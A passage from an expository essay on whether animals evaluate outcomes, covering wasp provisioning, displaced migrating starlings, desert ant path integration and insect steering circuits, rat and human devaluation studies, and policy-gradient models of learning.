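| The Peckhams | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | 4, 4 and 7 repetitions on three days |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions |
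| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Brockmann | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit in all 15 trials; 10 broke out of the loop; 5 gave up looking for the prey; 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repetition may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn around inside the burrow, so to skip it they would have to learn to turn at the entrance. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backward. On a steep slope, where caterpillars often slide away by themselves, one of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar six times. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned around, and pulled it in.

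We can't infer whether the wasp evaluates outcomes from whether it keeps repeating the visit or eventually stops. It might compare outcomes and still repeat the visit, because the visit takes little effort and prevents a jam that would take much more. It might also stop without evaluating anything, because a response can weaken each time something triggers it. Moving the cricket is a version of blocking the route, and it shows only how soon the wasp changes its routine.

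Baerends's experiments on provisioning in the wasp *Ammophila adriaansei* are more informative. The female stocks several nests at once, each over several days, and begins each later phase by inspecting the nest without bringing a caterpillar. Baerends and his wife replaced nests with plaster ones whose contents they could count and change. They found that the number of caterpillars and the size of the larva at the inspection affected how much food the wasp brought that day and even the next.

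Changing a nest's contents before the wasp visits resembles a devaluation test, because an extra caterpillar is worth less to a larva that already has plenty. The wasp passes this test. She must remember the state of each nest, so changing the contents before her visit also indirectly alters that memory. But a rule such as "bring several if the stock is low and none if it is high" would have the same effect without comparing outcomes, like the action table with separate entries for "hungry" and "full". An experimenter can move the target by shifting the landmarks around a nest. Digger wasps use such landmarks to find their nests, so they have a record of where to go, whether or not they rank anything.

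### Starlings released in Switzerland

Every autumn, starlings from northern Europe cross the Dutch coast on their way to winter in Britain, Ireland, the Low Countries and northern France. Between 1948 and 1957, the Dutch ornithologist Albert Perdeck's team caught 11,247 of them near The Hague, flew them about 600 kilometers to Switzerland and released them. Of these birds, 7,460 were in their first autumn and 3,787 were older. People later recovered 258 of the first-year birds and 101 of the adults. For comparison, the team also released about 7,500 first-year birds in the Netherlands.

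Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, reanalyzed the recoveries. They list 11,247 first-year birds and 3,588 adults for Switzerland, but the first number is evidently the total for both ages in Switzerland, and the second is the total for both ages in a later experiment in Spain. Their headings run clockwise from north, so 225° is southwest. First-year birds released in the Netherlands went in a mean direction of 220°. Those released in Switzerland went at 237°, which took them to southern France and northern Spain. Adults released in Switzerland and found in autumn had also gone southwest, at 211°, but those found in winter lay at 293°, toward their usual wintering grounds. These adult headings come from only 12 recoveries in each season, though five winter recoveries of adults released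 in Spain lay in a similar direction, at 287°.

Moving the birds by 600 kilometers has the same effect as moving the target relative to them. The adults corrected for the move, but the first-year birds did not. The simplest explanation is that the adults had learned where they wintered, while the young birds had only a direction and a rough duration. The adults' correction shows that they represented a target, as the set-point agent does, but it doesn't show that they ranked places.

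The birds' behavior in later seasons supports this reading. Newman and Warter (1960), reviewing Perdeck's work in *Recent Literature*, reported that birds displaced in their first autumn tended to return in their second to the abnormal area where they had wintered. They were heading for a place they had experienced, and nothing suggests that they compared it with England.

### What makes a young starling stop

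A fixed direction doesn't determine where a bird stops. To find out what does, Perdeck's team released another 2,703 first-year birds and 885 adults at Barcelona between 1959 and 1962. The Ebro valley, a favorite wintering place for starlings, begins about 150 kilometers to the southwest. *An Experiment on the Ending of Autumn Migration in Starlings* (Perdeck, 1964) reports 16 midwinter recoveries of young birds caught by October 23, when they still had much of their journey ahead. Nine of them had gone more than 300 kilometers, most to the far southwest of Spain. All 13 recoveries of young birds caught later in the season came from within 300 kilometers. After releases in Switzerland, a poor wintering area for starlings, only 2 of 33 late birds had stayed within that distance.

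So early in the season the birds keep going, even from a good wintering area, and later they stop if the surroundings are suitable. This is the closest the first-year birds come to evaluation, because they must somehow distinguish good places from bad ones. But they are checking their present surroundings, and the effect of that check depends on the date. The early birds at Barcelona had little to gain from flying on and did so anyway, as an agent without outcome evaluation would in a devaluation test.

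### Whether the heading is inherited

Starlings are sociable, so the displaced young birds may have followed local flocks. Perdeck acknowledged this possibility, and Berdahl, Kao and colleagues (2018), in *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture*, accepted it as the explanation. Pot and colleagues tested it with old records of Swiss and Spanish starlings. Birds ringed in Switzerland in autumn headed in a direction of 215°, significantly more southerly than the displaced birds. Some also crossed to North Africa, but none of the displaced young birds did. The few records of local birds in Spain showed no common direction. Pot (2025), in *Data from: Correction*, posted data for a correction to this analysis and reached the same conclusion in the summary.

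The evidence against copying after release is fairly strong, but the young birds were already migrating when the team caught them and could have learned the direction from older birds on the way. Pot and colleagues leave open whether learning contributed. Experiments with caged birds of other species make an inherited heading more plausible. Wynn, Leberecht and colleagues (2023) found in *Naive songbirds show seasonally appropriate spring orientation in the laboratory* that young blackcaps that had never completed a migration faced the correct direction for spring migration.

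Crossing populations can alter the inherited variable. Hybrids between songbird populations with different routes take intermediate ones, as we would expect if the heading is a quantity that each bird inherits and follows. If each bird instead chose the better of its parents' destinations, we would expect it to head for one of them.

### Young birds that do correct

Later displacement experiments complicate the contrast between young and old birds. Researchers moved common cuckoos, whose young migrate without their parents, 1,800 kilometers east from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia. *Flying on their own wings* (Thorup, Vega and colleagues, 2020) reports that some young cuckoos compensated on their first migration while others made little or no correction, and that adults varied in the same way. The 2025 review *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* adds young whitethroats,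 garden warblers and willow warblers that compensated for shifts of more than 1,000 kilometers. It suggests that young cuckoos inherit spatial landmarks as well as a timed program, which would give them a target representation for a place they have never been.

But a bird can also correct its course without a target. *Predicting performance of naïve migratory animals, from many wrongs to self-correction* (2022) examines birds that steer by the sun and use an internal clock to allow for the sun's movement. If someone moves such a bird 28° of longitude east at a latitude of 55°, the sun will be farther along its path than the bird's clock indicates until the clock adjusts. A bird that keeps its usual angle to the sun will therefore turn west, back toward its old route, by about 28° × sin 55° = 23°. The displaced cuckoos had turned by an estimated 21°. Young songbirds displaced to the Faroe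 Islands turned by more than this mechanism predicts, so it can't account for every correction. Still, a course correction after displacement doesn't by itself show that the animal has a destination.

### How selection does the evaluating

Differences in survival can explain why a young starling's heading usually leads to a place where it can survive the winter. Suppose each starling inherits one of two headings, and 60% of birds with heading A survive the winter, compared with 50% of birds with heading B. Suppose also that survivors have equal numbers of young, which inherit their parents' heading. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so if A starts at 1% of the population, it will be in the majority after 26 generations. Heading A spreads because more of the birds that have it survive, without any bird comparing the two destinations. Each new bird inherits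 a heading but no record of the deaths that favored it.

Natural selection evaluates behavior from outside the animal. It can favor early steps because of a late result, since survival depends on the whole journey. Nothing has to assign a value to the first night's flight. Selection does need variation to work on. Fabre, who rejected evolution, believed that a wasp's instincts could never have varied appreciably because any deviation would mean extinction. But the Peckhams reported variation in every detail of the behavior, from the shape of the nest to the method of stinging.

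Selection can also produce an organism that does some evaluating itself. A young starling inherits a compass heading to follow, whereas *E. coli* inherits a way of measuring the concentration of certain chemicals and adjusting its runs in response. This lets the bacterium find food in places where none of its ancestors has been, as long as the same chemicals still lead to food. Selection has fixed what counts as better in both cases, but only the bacterium makes a comparison as it acts.

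An inherited rule keeps producing the same response outside the conditions that shaped it, and the organism may have no way to detect the error. Adler's mutants gathered around a sugar they couldn't use, and Fabre's wasps repeated a visit only because an experimenter had interfered. The young starlings missed their population's wintering grounds, but the harm to them is less certain, since some survived in France or Spain and returned there the next year.

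A lasting change in climate would be a harder test because it would affect every generation. Pot and colleagues conclude that starlings could adopt a new route only through genetic change, which would be relatively slow. Even the figure of 26 generations in the example is based on the assumption that one bird in a hundred already has the better heading.

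## Desert ants that walk straight home

Perdeck's young starlings kept to a fixed heading after their move to Switzerland, apparently because they had no record of where they were. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* keeps such a record. It lives on the salt pans of North Africa, which have almost no landmarks, and scavenges for insects that have died in the heat. A foraging ant may wander more than 100 meters from home on a winding path. Once it finds food, it walks back in a nearly straight line to its nest, an inconspicuous hole in the ground. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen explained in 1996 that the ant suits experiments because it lays no scent trails and travels on foot, so an observer can record its whole course.

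### A running total of steps

The ant navigates by path integration, which means that it keeps a running total of its own movements. Each stride has a length and a compass direction, which the ant reads mainly from the sky. If stride i has length sᵢ and direction θᵢ, measured clockwise from north, the ant's distances east and north of the nest are

x = Σ sᵢ sin θᵢ and y = Σ sᵢ cos θᵢ.

The home vector, (−x, −y), gives the direction and distance from the ant to the nest. An ant that has gone 30 meters east and then 40 meters north has walked 70 meters, but its home vector is √(30² + 40²) = 50 meters long and points about 37° west of south. At 13 millimeters a stride, the ant takes about 5,400 strides on the way out and 3,800 on the way back. Loops cancel out in the total, so the ant can walk straight home however tangled its outward path was.

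The ant keeps adding its movements to the home vector as it walks back, and the vector shrinks to zero as it arrives. Small errors build up over thousands of strides, so the ant usually misses the entrance slightly. It then searches in widening loops around the spot where the vector reached zero. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes a computer model in which these loops arise without a separate search program. The simulated ant turns at random when its vector is near zero, but as it wanders off, the vector grows again until it steers the ant back.

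### Carrying the ant somewhere else

Suppose someone catches the ant at the food, carries it 10 meters east in a closed box and lets it go. The ant takes no strides during the ride, so its home vector is still 30 meters west and 40 meters south. It walks the 50 meters in that direction, ends up 10 meters east of the nest, and starts searching there.

*Searching behaviour of desert ants, genus Cataglyphis (Formicidae, Hymenoptera)* (Wehner and Srinivasan, 1981) found that real ants, when displaced, also walked the full length of their home vector and then searched around the place where the nest would have been. An Australian desert ant, *Melophorus bagoti*, starts searching after about half the distance. In channels that hide the surroundings, both species cover the whole distance, so the Australian ant seems to integrate its path equally well but stop early because the scenery is unfamiliar.

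*Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner carried *Cataglyphis* ants from the food directly to the nest entrance. The ants did not go in, although the nest's smell and small landmarks were present and nestmates were running in and out. They hurried away in the direction that would have taken them home from the food. The ant's running total of the distance and direction it has walked resets to zero only inside the nest, whether the ant walks in or an experimenter forces it in.

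These ants were already at their nest, and unless they failed to recognize it, they left because their home vector had not reached zero. An agent that compared being at the nest with being 50 meters out in the desert would have stayed. The ants behaved like the set-point agent at the fork, which walks to the location its stored number specifies.

### Longer and shorter legs

The ant has to measure distance to keep its total. It does so accurately whatever load it carries, which is evidence against the old idea that it estimates distance from the energy it has used. It can also measure distance in complete darkness, so it doesn't depend on watching the ground go by. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether it measures distance by its strides.

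The researchers trained ants to walk 10 meters through a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder, then caught them at the feeder. They lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and shortened others' by cutting them at mid-shin. Each ant got a piece of food and started home in a longer channel parallel to the first. An ant that has used up its home vector makes a U-turn and paces back and forth, so its turning points show where it expects the nest. The researchers later returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their new legs. The table gives the median distance for 25 ants in each group.

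| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward walk |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal, for comparison | 10.20 m | |

The second test rules out clumsiness or injury as the cause of the errors. The ants walked out and back on the same legs, so equal numbers of strides covered equal distances, and the errors disappeared.

Stride length explains the results less well for ants on stilts. High-speed film showed strides of 14.8 millimeters on stilts and 13.0 on normal legs, which would predict a run of about 11.6 meters. The researchers closed most of the gap by assuming that ants on stilts would run faster, with longer strides, although the ones they timed were slightly slower than normal. In 2007 they compared strides at the same stepping rate and found good agreement. *Two distance memories in desert ants* (2018) describes a second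 way that *Cataglyphis* measures distance, from the movement of the ground's image across its eyes.

### A compass, a goal and the difference between them

Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, proposed a circuit that could keep the total in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* (2024) describes the circuit's two main cell populations. Compass cells in eight columns represent the current heading along directions 45° apart. The second population accumulates a speed signal that depends on that heading.

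In simplified form, each memory cell adds up how far the insect has moved in the cell's own direction. After 30 meters east and 40 meters north, the north cell holds 40, the northeast cell 49.5, the east cell 30 and the southeast cell −7.1. The four opposite cells hold the same numbers with the sign reversed. Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so they would add these amounts to a baseline. The eight numbers form a wave. Its height is the distance from the nest, and its peak lies in the direction the insect has traveled, so the insect must face the opposite way to go home.

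Stone and colleagues' circuit steers by comparing the current heading with the desired one, and they suggested that path integration may have evolved from this more basic comparison. In 2024, two groups found cells in fruit flies that make this comparison. The flies walked on a floating ball while a bright bar moved around them as a distant landmark would. In this setup, flies often walk hundreds of body lengths in one arbitrary direction.

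Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, recorded the compass cells and a population called FC2. In each, the position of a patch of activity marks a direction. When the experimenters suddenly shifted the bar by 90° and the fly turned back to its old heading, the patch in the compass cells had moved by about 90°, while the one in FC2 had stayed in place. They then used a laser to activate FC2 cells at either of two spots that should correspond to nearly opposite directions. The flies' headings differed by 166° on average between the two spots, so changing FC2 activity changes where the fly goes, as expected if FC2 represents its target direction.

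A third population, PFL3, converts the difference between heading and goal into a turn. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) describe it as comparing the goal with two copies of the heading, one shifted 67.5° to the left and the other 67.5° to the right. The circuit adds the goal vector to each copy, and the longer sum determines the turn.

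Suppose a fly faces 30° to the right of its goal and every vector has length 1. The left copy is 37.5° from the goal, so its sum with the goal vector has length 2 cos 18.75° = 1.89. The right copy is 97.5° from the goal, so its sum has length 2 cos 48.75° = 1.32. The left sum is longer, so the fly turns left. When the fly faces its goal, both sums are 1.66 and it goes straight.

The two sums are also equal when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so it might get stuck there. Westeinde and colleagues found that a related population of neurons, PFL2, is most active when the fly faces this way. When they stimulated these neurons, the fly turned quickly, often in an unpredictable direction.

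The shifted copies are the headings the fly would have after turning 67.5° to the left or right, and the circuit favors the turn that would bring the fly closer to its goal. The shift is a poor candidate for a prediction, because the wiring fixes its size however far the fly actually turns. This weakens the case for calling the process a small act of evaluation, in which the circuit predicts the result of each turn and selects the better one. The circuit also takes the goal as given, and it persistently steered the flies on the ball in directions that led to nothing.

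Westeinde and colleagues suggest that an insect might steer more vigorously when a remembered goal is especially valuable. Value would then affect how firmly the insect holds its course without affecting where the course leads.

These experiments tested how flies hold a direction, not how ants reach a particular place. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (April 2026) treats straight-line walking, path integration and long-distance migration as versions of the same problem, that of finding the difference between the current and desired directions. An inherited migration heading and a home vector could then both feed the same steering cells.

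### Two feeders and a shortcut

The home vector records the ant's position relative to the nest, so home is the point where the vector reaches zero. A remembered food site is a clearer example of a represented target. When an ant finds a good site, it stores the vector from the nest to that site and can use it again days later. On the next trip, it walks until the record of its position matches the stored vector.

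Voegeli and colleagues tested how ants use two such memories. They trained ants in channels to visit feeder A, 4.5 meters from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 meters from the nest in a direction 45° from A's. Each ant made four runs to A, four to B and two more to A. The experimenters then removed the food at A and opened a new channel that ran past A. B's location was 4.1 meters along this channel, on one side of A. The channel walls hid all landmarks, and no ant had ever walked between the feeders.

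Of the 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side. Of 17 ants that knew only feeder A, 8 turned first on the left and 9 on the right. Over time, the ants with two memories shifted their search toward B. They also made the errors expected from path integration. In a channel, an ant sees only a strip of sky, which distorts its compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The ants concentrated their search closer to where this distortion should have made B seem to be than to B's actual location.

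The shortcut needs less computation than it seems to, because the ant never has to subtract one stored memory from another. Its walk to the first feeder is already in its running total. In the earlier example, the ant stands at a feeder 30 meters east and 40 meters north of the nest. Suppose it also remembers a feeder 60 meters due east of the nest. It loads that memory, (60, 0), and subtracts its running total, (30, 40). The result is (30, −40), a straight walk of 50 meters. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* that small additions to Stone's circuit would let it store food vectors and take shortcuts of this kind.

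### What ants learn from views

Where there are landmarks, ants also learn what their surroundings look like. They store these views in the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures that also hold memories of smells. *Aversive view memories and risk perception in navigating ants* (2022) describes the likely mechanism. Each view activates its own combination of cells, which connect to output neurons that promote either approach or avoidance. When something good or bad happens, dopamine-releasing neurons change the strength of these connections, so the same view later produces more approach or more avoidance. The balance between the two is the view's valence.

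According to the review *Varieties of visual navigation in insects* (2022), ants keep walking when they see a view with positive valence and hesitate or turn away when the valence is negative. Each new experience at a place adjusts the valence of the views there. Finding food appears to strengthen view memories more than getting home does.

When an ant turns away from a view linked with a bad experience, it is responding to the view's valence, which is a cached value. The ant is therefore evaluating outcomes, even if it doesn't predict that the experience will happen again.

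A view can become attractive without a reward, though. *Opponent processes in visual memories* (2020) models an ant that learns one set of views while facing its goal and another while facing away from it. The ant is drawn to views in the first set and turns away from those in the second. To sort them, it only needs to know the direction of the goal, which path integration can provide.

*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (May 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. They learned to estimate the home vector from what they saw, with path integration providing the correct answers. In such systems, an attractive view indicates only the direction of home. How an ant responds to bad experiences is therefore better evidence of evaluation than its ability to follow a familiar route.

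### Whether insects have a map

In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats form a cognitive map, an overall picture of how places and routes relate to one another. Researchers still dispute whether insects do too. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023) gives a criterion: an animal with such a map could recognize a view and recall the vector for that place. It could also use a vector to predict what it would see there, which would amount to having a world model.

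The best-known evidence comes from honeybees that Randolf Menzel's team tracked by radar. The team trained bees to visit a feeder, caught them after feeding, and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew the course that would have taken them home from the feeder, then searched in widening loops. Most then flew directly to the hive. Menzel's team concluded that the bees had used a mental map to work out where they were.

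Cruse and Wehner reproduced this behavior in a simulated bee that stores a separate direction for each familiar landmark but no information about how the landmarks lie relative to one another. When the bee comes across a familiar landmark during its search, it follows the direction stored for that landmark. The model accounts less well for the few real bees that flew to the feeder first and then home. Cruse and Wehner explain these flights by assuming that the bee's motivations to fly out and to fly home alternate, but they leave open why a bee that has just fed would be motivated to fly out.

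Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees link their memories of places into a network and that bees following another bee's dance expect the landmarks along the indicated route. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* (2024) also favors a map, but acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish a map from a memory that attaches a home vector to each known place.

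The evidence from ants suggests that they don't use a map. *Ant Navigation* (2006) reports that homing ants released at a spot they had passed on the way out immediately headed in the direction of their home vector. Voegeli and colleagues explain that the views an ant learns on the way out don't guide it back. They also propose a sharper test, in which ants would learn the scenery at two feeders and researchers would then carry an ant from the nest to one of them before it had taken a step. Its running total would be zero, so path integration couldn't supply the route to the other feeder, but a map could. Preliminary trials with *Cataglyphis* gave negative results.

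Bumblebees may be closer to having a map. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee as foundation* that walking bumblebees keep several vectors in long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar place, as a map made of vectors would require.

For flying insects, even path integration is uncertain. The review *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (March 2025) found no conclusive evidence of it. In November 2025, *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* reported that bees forced to leave the hive through a tunnel pointing off course turned toward where the feeder should have been as soon as they came out, with no landmark to prompt the turn. This is a version of blocking the route, and path integration alone can explain how the bees passed. However, they were reluctant to fly detours of more than 60°, so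 the experiment covers only modest corrections.

Shortcuts have also become weaker evidence for a cognitive map in rats, the animal Tolman first proposed it for. The meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (January 2026) found that only about 17% of studies using Tolman's maze reported a significant preference for the shortcut. Separate vectors and views seem to be enough to explain how *Cataglyphis* gets home, while the case of the honeybee remains open. Even if honeybees have a map, it would represent where places are without ranking them.

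### Choosing between nest and food

An ant with several stored vectors has to follow one of them. A defender of evaluation can argue that the ant must first compare the worth of its possible destinations, and that steering only carries out the resulting choice.

The argument is weak when applied to the choice between nest and food. In Cruse and Wehner's model, one unit stands for going out and another for going home, and each inhibits the other, so only one stays active. Leaving the nest activates the first, and finding food activates the second. Nothing in the model compares the value of being home with the value of finding more food. The switch works like an action table with separate entries for "carrying food" and "not carrying food".

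The case for internal evaluation is stronger when the ant chooses between two feeders. The model has a competing unit for each feeder, and food quality can affect how active that unit is. Suppose the unit for A has a strength of 0.8 and the unit for B has 0.5. The ant goes to A and finds nothing. It keeps searching there as A's strength falls to 0.6, but when A's strength drops to 0.4, B's unit wins and the ant leaves. The ant's behavior changes only when the order of the strengths changes, as it should in a ranking. If the strengths reflect food quality, they are cached values.

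Voegeli and colleagues also think that ants give each food vector a weight, which may depend on the food's quality, its distance and the time since the last visit. But their experiment did not vary food quality, and a rule such as "if this place is empty, try the other one" would explain the shortcut equally well. A fairer test would be to train ants on a rich feeder and a poor one, equally distant and equally recently visited, and record where they go first. A preference for the rich feeder would be evidence that the weights reflect outcomes. To test whether the ants also anticipate what they will find, an experimenter would have to make the rich food less desirable to them while they are in the nest, then record where they go on their next trip.

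## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

Psychologists have tested rats in this way since 1981, when Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the experiment that later studies are modeled on. They wanted to know what a rat learns when it is trained to press a lever for food. According to Edward Thorndike, food only strengthens a link between the lever and the press, and the rat need not learn that the press produces food. Tolman thought that the rat does learn this. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) explains that the two views make different predictions about a rat that no longer wants the food.

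### Spoiling the food away from the lever

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, in a place with no lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill, or by letting it eat as many as it wants. The rat then goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers food, and the experimenter counts its presses.

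A full rat might press less because it is less hungry. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes the usual way to rule this out. For an hour before each test, the rats could eat as many pellets as they wanted. Before one test, these were the kind they had earned by pressing, and before the other, a kind they had eaten before but never worked for. They were full both times, so a difference in pressing had to come from how much they valued the particular pellet. In each test, pressing the lever earned no food for the first 5 minutes. It then earned pellets for 25 minutes, which let the rats discover what the pellets were now worth to them.

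After moderate training, such as four daily sessions, rats usually press much less for a food they no longer want. After extensive training, such as 15 sessions, they usually keep pressing. Psychologists call the first behavior goal-directed and the second habitual.

Brain damage can reverse either result. Lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, part of a structure deep in the forebrain, make extensively trained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Lesions in the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, make moderately trained rats lose their sensitivity. So a rat seems to have two ways of controlling the same lever press, and either can take over when the other fails.

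Repetition alone doesn't determine whether rats keep working for food they no longer want. Rats that work for two different foods with two different actions remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In an experiment reported in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats working for sugar solution became insensitive to devaluation and rats working for grain pellets did not, though both groups had pressed about equally in training. Each group had only five rats. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes a form of lever-press learning that is insensitive to devaluation from the start.

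### People are harder to turn into creatures of habit

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same shift in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate their fill of one. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training. In one, participants responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so pressing the pedal for that wrist no longer served a purpose. Participants who had practiced 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing it than those who had practiced twice.

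The last attempt used popcorn and M&Ms. The one-day group pressed about 2,100 times in training and the three-day group about 11,400. After eating their fill of one snack, the one-day group slowed down by 1.1 presses per second for that snack and sped up by 0.31 for the other. The three-day group slowed down by 1.65 for the snack they had eaten and by 0.26 for the other. The change in pressing rate therefore differed between the two snacks by about 1.4 presses per second in both groups, even though the three-day group had practiced about five times as much.

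De Wit and colleagues note that participants in all five experiments still responded somewhat for the devalued outcome, so they may have formed some habit. But three days may be too short for a habit to form, since one diary study found that everyday habits take 66 days on average. In a field experiment they cite, people's reported habit of eating popcorn at the cinema predicted how much stale popcorn they ate in a cinema, but not in a meeting room.

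Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' phones and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Yet the most engaged players, who got the most training and the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and did not find the expected shift to habit. The effect of training is much better established in rats than in people.

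### Planning in competition with cached values

Daw and colleagues proposed the standard explanation in a 2005 paper on competition between brain systems. In their account, one system plans. It has learned that a press delivers a pellet to the food tray and that entering the tray yields the pellet, so it can work out what a press is worth now. The other stores a cached value for each action. Illness or a full stomach immediately lowers the planned value of pressing, but the cached value stays the same until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

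In their model, the system with the more certain estimate controls each action. Planning works well with little experience, but every simulated step adds error. Cached values take more practice to learn but then need almost no computation to use.

Suppose planning has an uncertainty of 0.005 plus 0.01 for each simulated step, and cached values have an uncertainty of 0.05 after moderate training and 0.02 after extensive training. The lever press is two steps from the food, so its planned value has an uncertainty of 0.025. Entering the tray is one step away, so its planned value has an uncertainty of 0.015. Planning controls both actions after moderate training. After extensive training, the cached value controls the lever press, while planning still controls tray entry. If the rat divides its practice between two levers, the cached uncertainty might fall only to 0.03, and planning would still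 control the lever presses.

The evidence that tray entry still depends on planning is weaker than the evidence about the lever. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the intact rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

On this account, a rat with a habit still evaluates outcomes, because it chooses the action with the highest stored value, even if that value is out of date.

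### Habits that only count repetitions

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that habits may not involve values at all. They describe a model that Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig published in full in 2019. In it, an action becomes habitual because the animal has often performed it in a particular situation, whatever the result.

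Suppose the strength of a habit starts at 0 and moves 1% of the remaining distance toward 1 with every press. It reaches 0.39 after 50 presses and 0.95 after 300. The size of the reward isn't part of the calculation, so the strength is the same whether each press earns ten pellets or none.

Habit can't make the animal press in the first place, so the model also includes a goal-directed system that learns values. Each choice depends on a weighted combination of these values and habit strengths. In one simulation, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities switched. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system kept favoring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

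The habit system doesn't rank outcomes, but it copies the earlier choices of a system in the same brain that does. In a related model by Karl Friston and colleagues, an agent also acquires habits by observing its own goal-directed behavior.

Evidence from both the brain and behavior counts against equating habit with cached values. Brain areas active in model-free learning overlap with those for model-based learning, and mostly with areas that goal-directed behavior depends on. De Wit and colleagues also cite two studies in which people's reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to their performance after devaluation. An exploratory analysis of the phone game even linked model-free learning with goal-directed behavior. These findings challenge the standard account, but they don't confirm that repetition creates habits.

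*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* takes a position between these two. It describes habits as links between a context and a response that was often rewarded there, and argues that they do not depend on goals once formed. Reward could then affect learning even if the learner stores no value.

### How reward can train a policy without leaving a value

In *Value-free reinforcement learning* (2021), Bennett, Niv and Langdon propose such a mechanism for animal learning. They argue that policy-gradient models, which adjust a policy directly, explain several recent behavioral and neural findings more simply than models that compare learned values. Engineers also use policy-gradient methods to train artificial neural networks.

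In its simplest form, known as REINFORCE, the update for one action is

w ← w + α R ∇ ln π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and w is the weights, the adjustable numbers that set this probability. R is the return, the total reward from that action to the end of the run, often with later rewards counting for less. The gradient ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction to change the weights to make the action more likely. The learning rate α controls the size of the change.

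Suppose a rat can press the lever or wait, and each option has one weight. A common rule, which *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* sets out, turns these weights into probabilities:

π(press) = e^w(press) / (e^w(press) + e^w(wait)).

Both weights start at 0, so the rat presses with a probability of 0.5. It presses and gets a pellet worth 1. With this rule, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the pressing weight and −0.5 for the waiting weight. If α is 1, the pressing weight rises to 0.5 and the waiting weight falls to −0.5. The probability of pressing is now 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

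The rat then discards R. When it next sees the lever, its policy uses only the two weights, and neither is an estimate of reward. A cached value for pressing would level off at 1, the worth of the pellet, but the weight for pressing passes 1 on the fourth rewarded press and keeps rising. If the pellet becomes worthless while the rat is away from the lever, the weights stay the same and the rat presses as before.

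In another example, from Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up always choosing the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The weights no longer contain the information needed to rank the actions, because the fourth action is as good as the third but has the same weight as the worst.

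Rats eventually stop pressing when food stops arriving, but the simple update doesn't produce this behavior unless the model penalizes pressing, because R is 0 and the weights don't change. A standard remedy is to subtract an expected reward from R, so that a press without food gives a negative result and makes pressing less likely. If a critic supplies the expected reward, the animal does store a value, but it uses that value to adjust its policy rather than to choose actions.

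Even the simple update uses R, which Fox and Loewenstein count as an estimate of value. They also argue that the method is less simple than it looks, because the learner has to remember its whole run until the return is known, while a learner with cached values can update after every step.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, likewise argues that the method uses value during learning, and adds that even a finished policy contains information about value because it shows which actions have the highest expected value. The second argument is weaker, because an observer who knew the training had succeeded could infer that pressing was best but not how much it was worth, and the policy itself would select actions without using a ranking.

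### Whether the brain contains value signals

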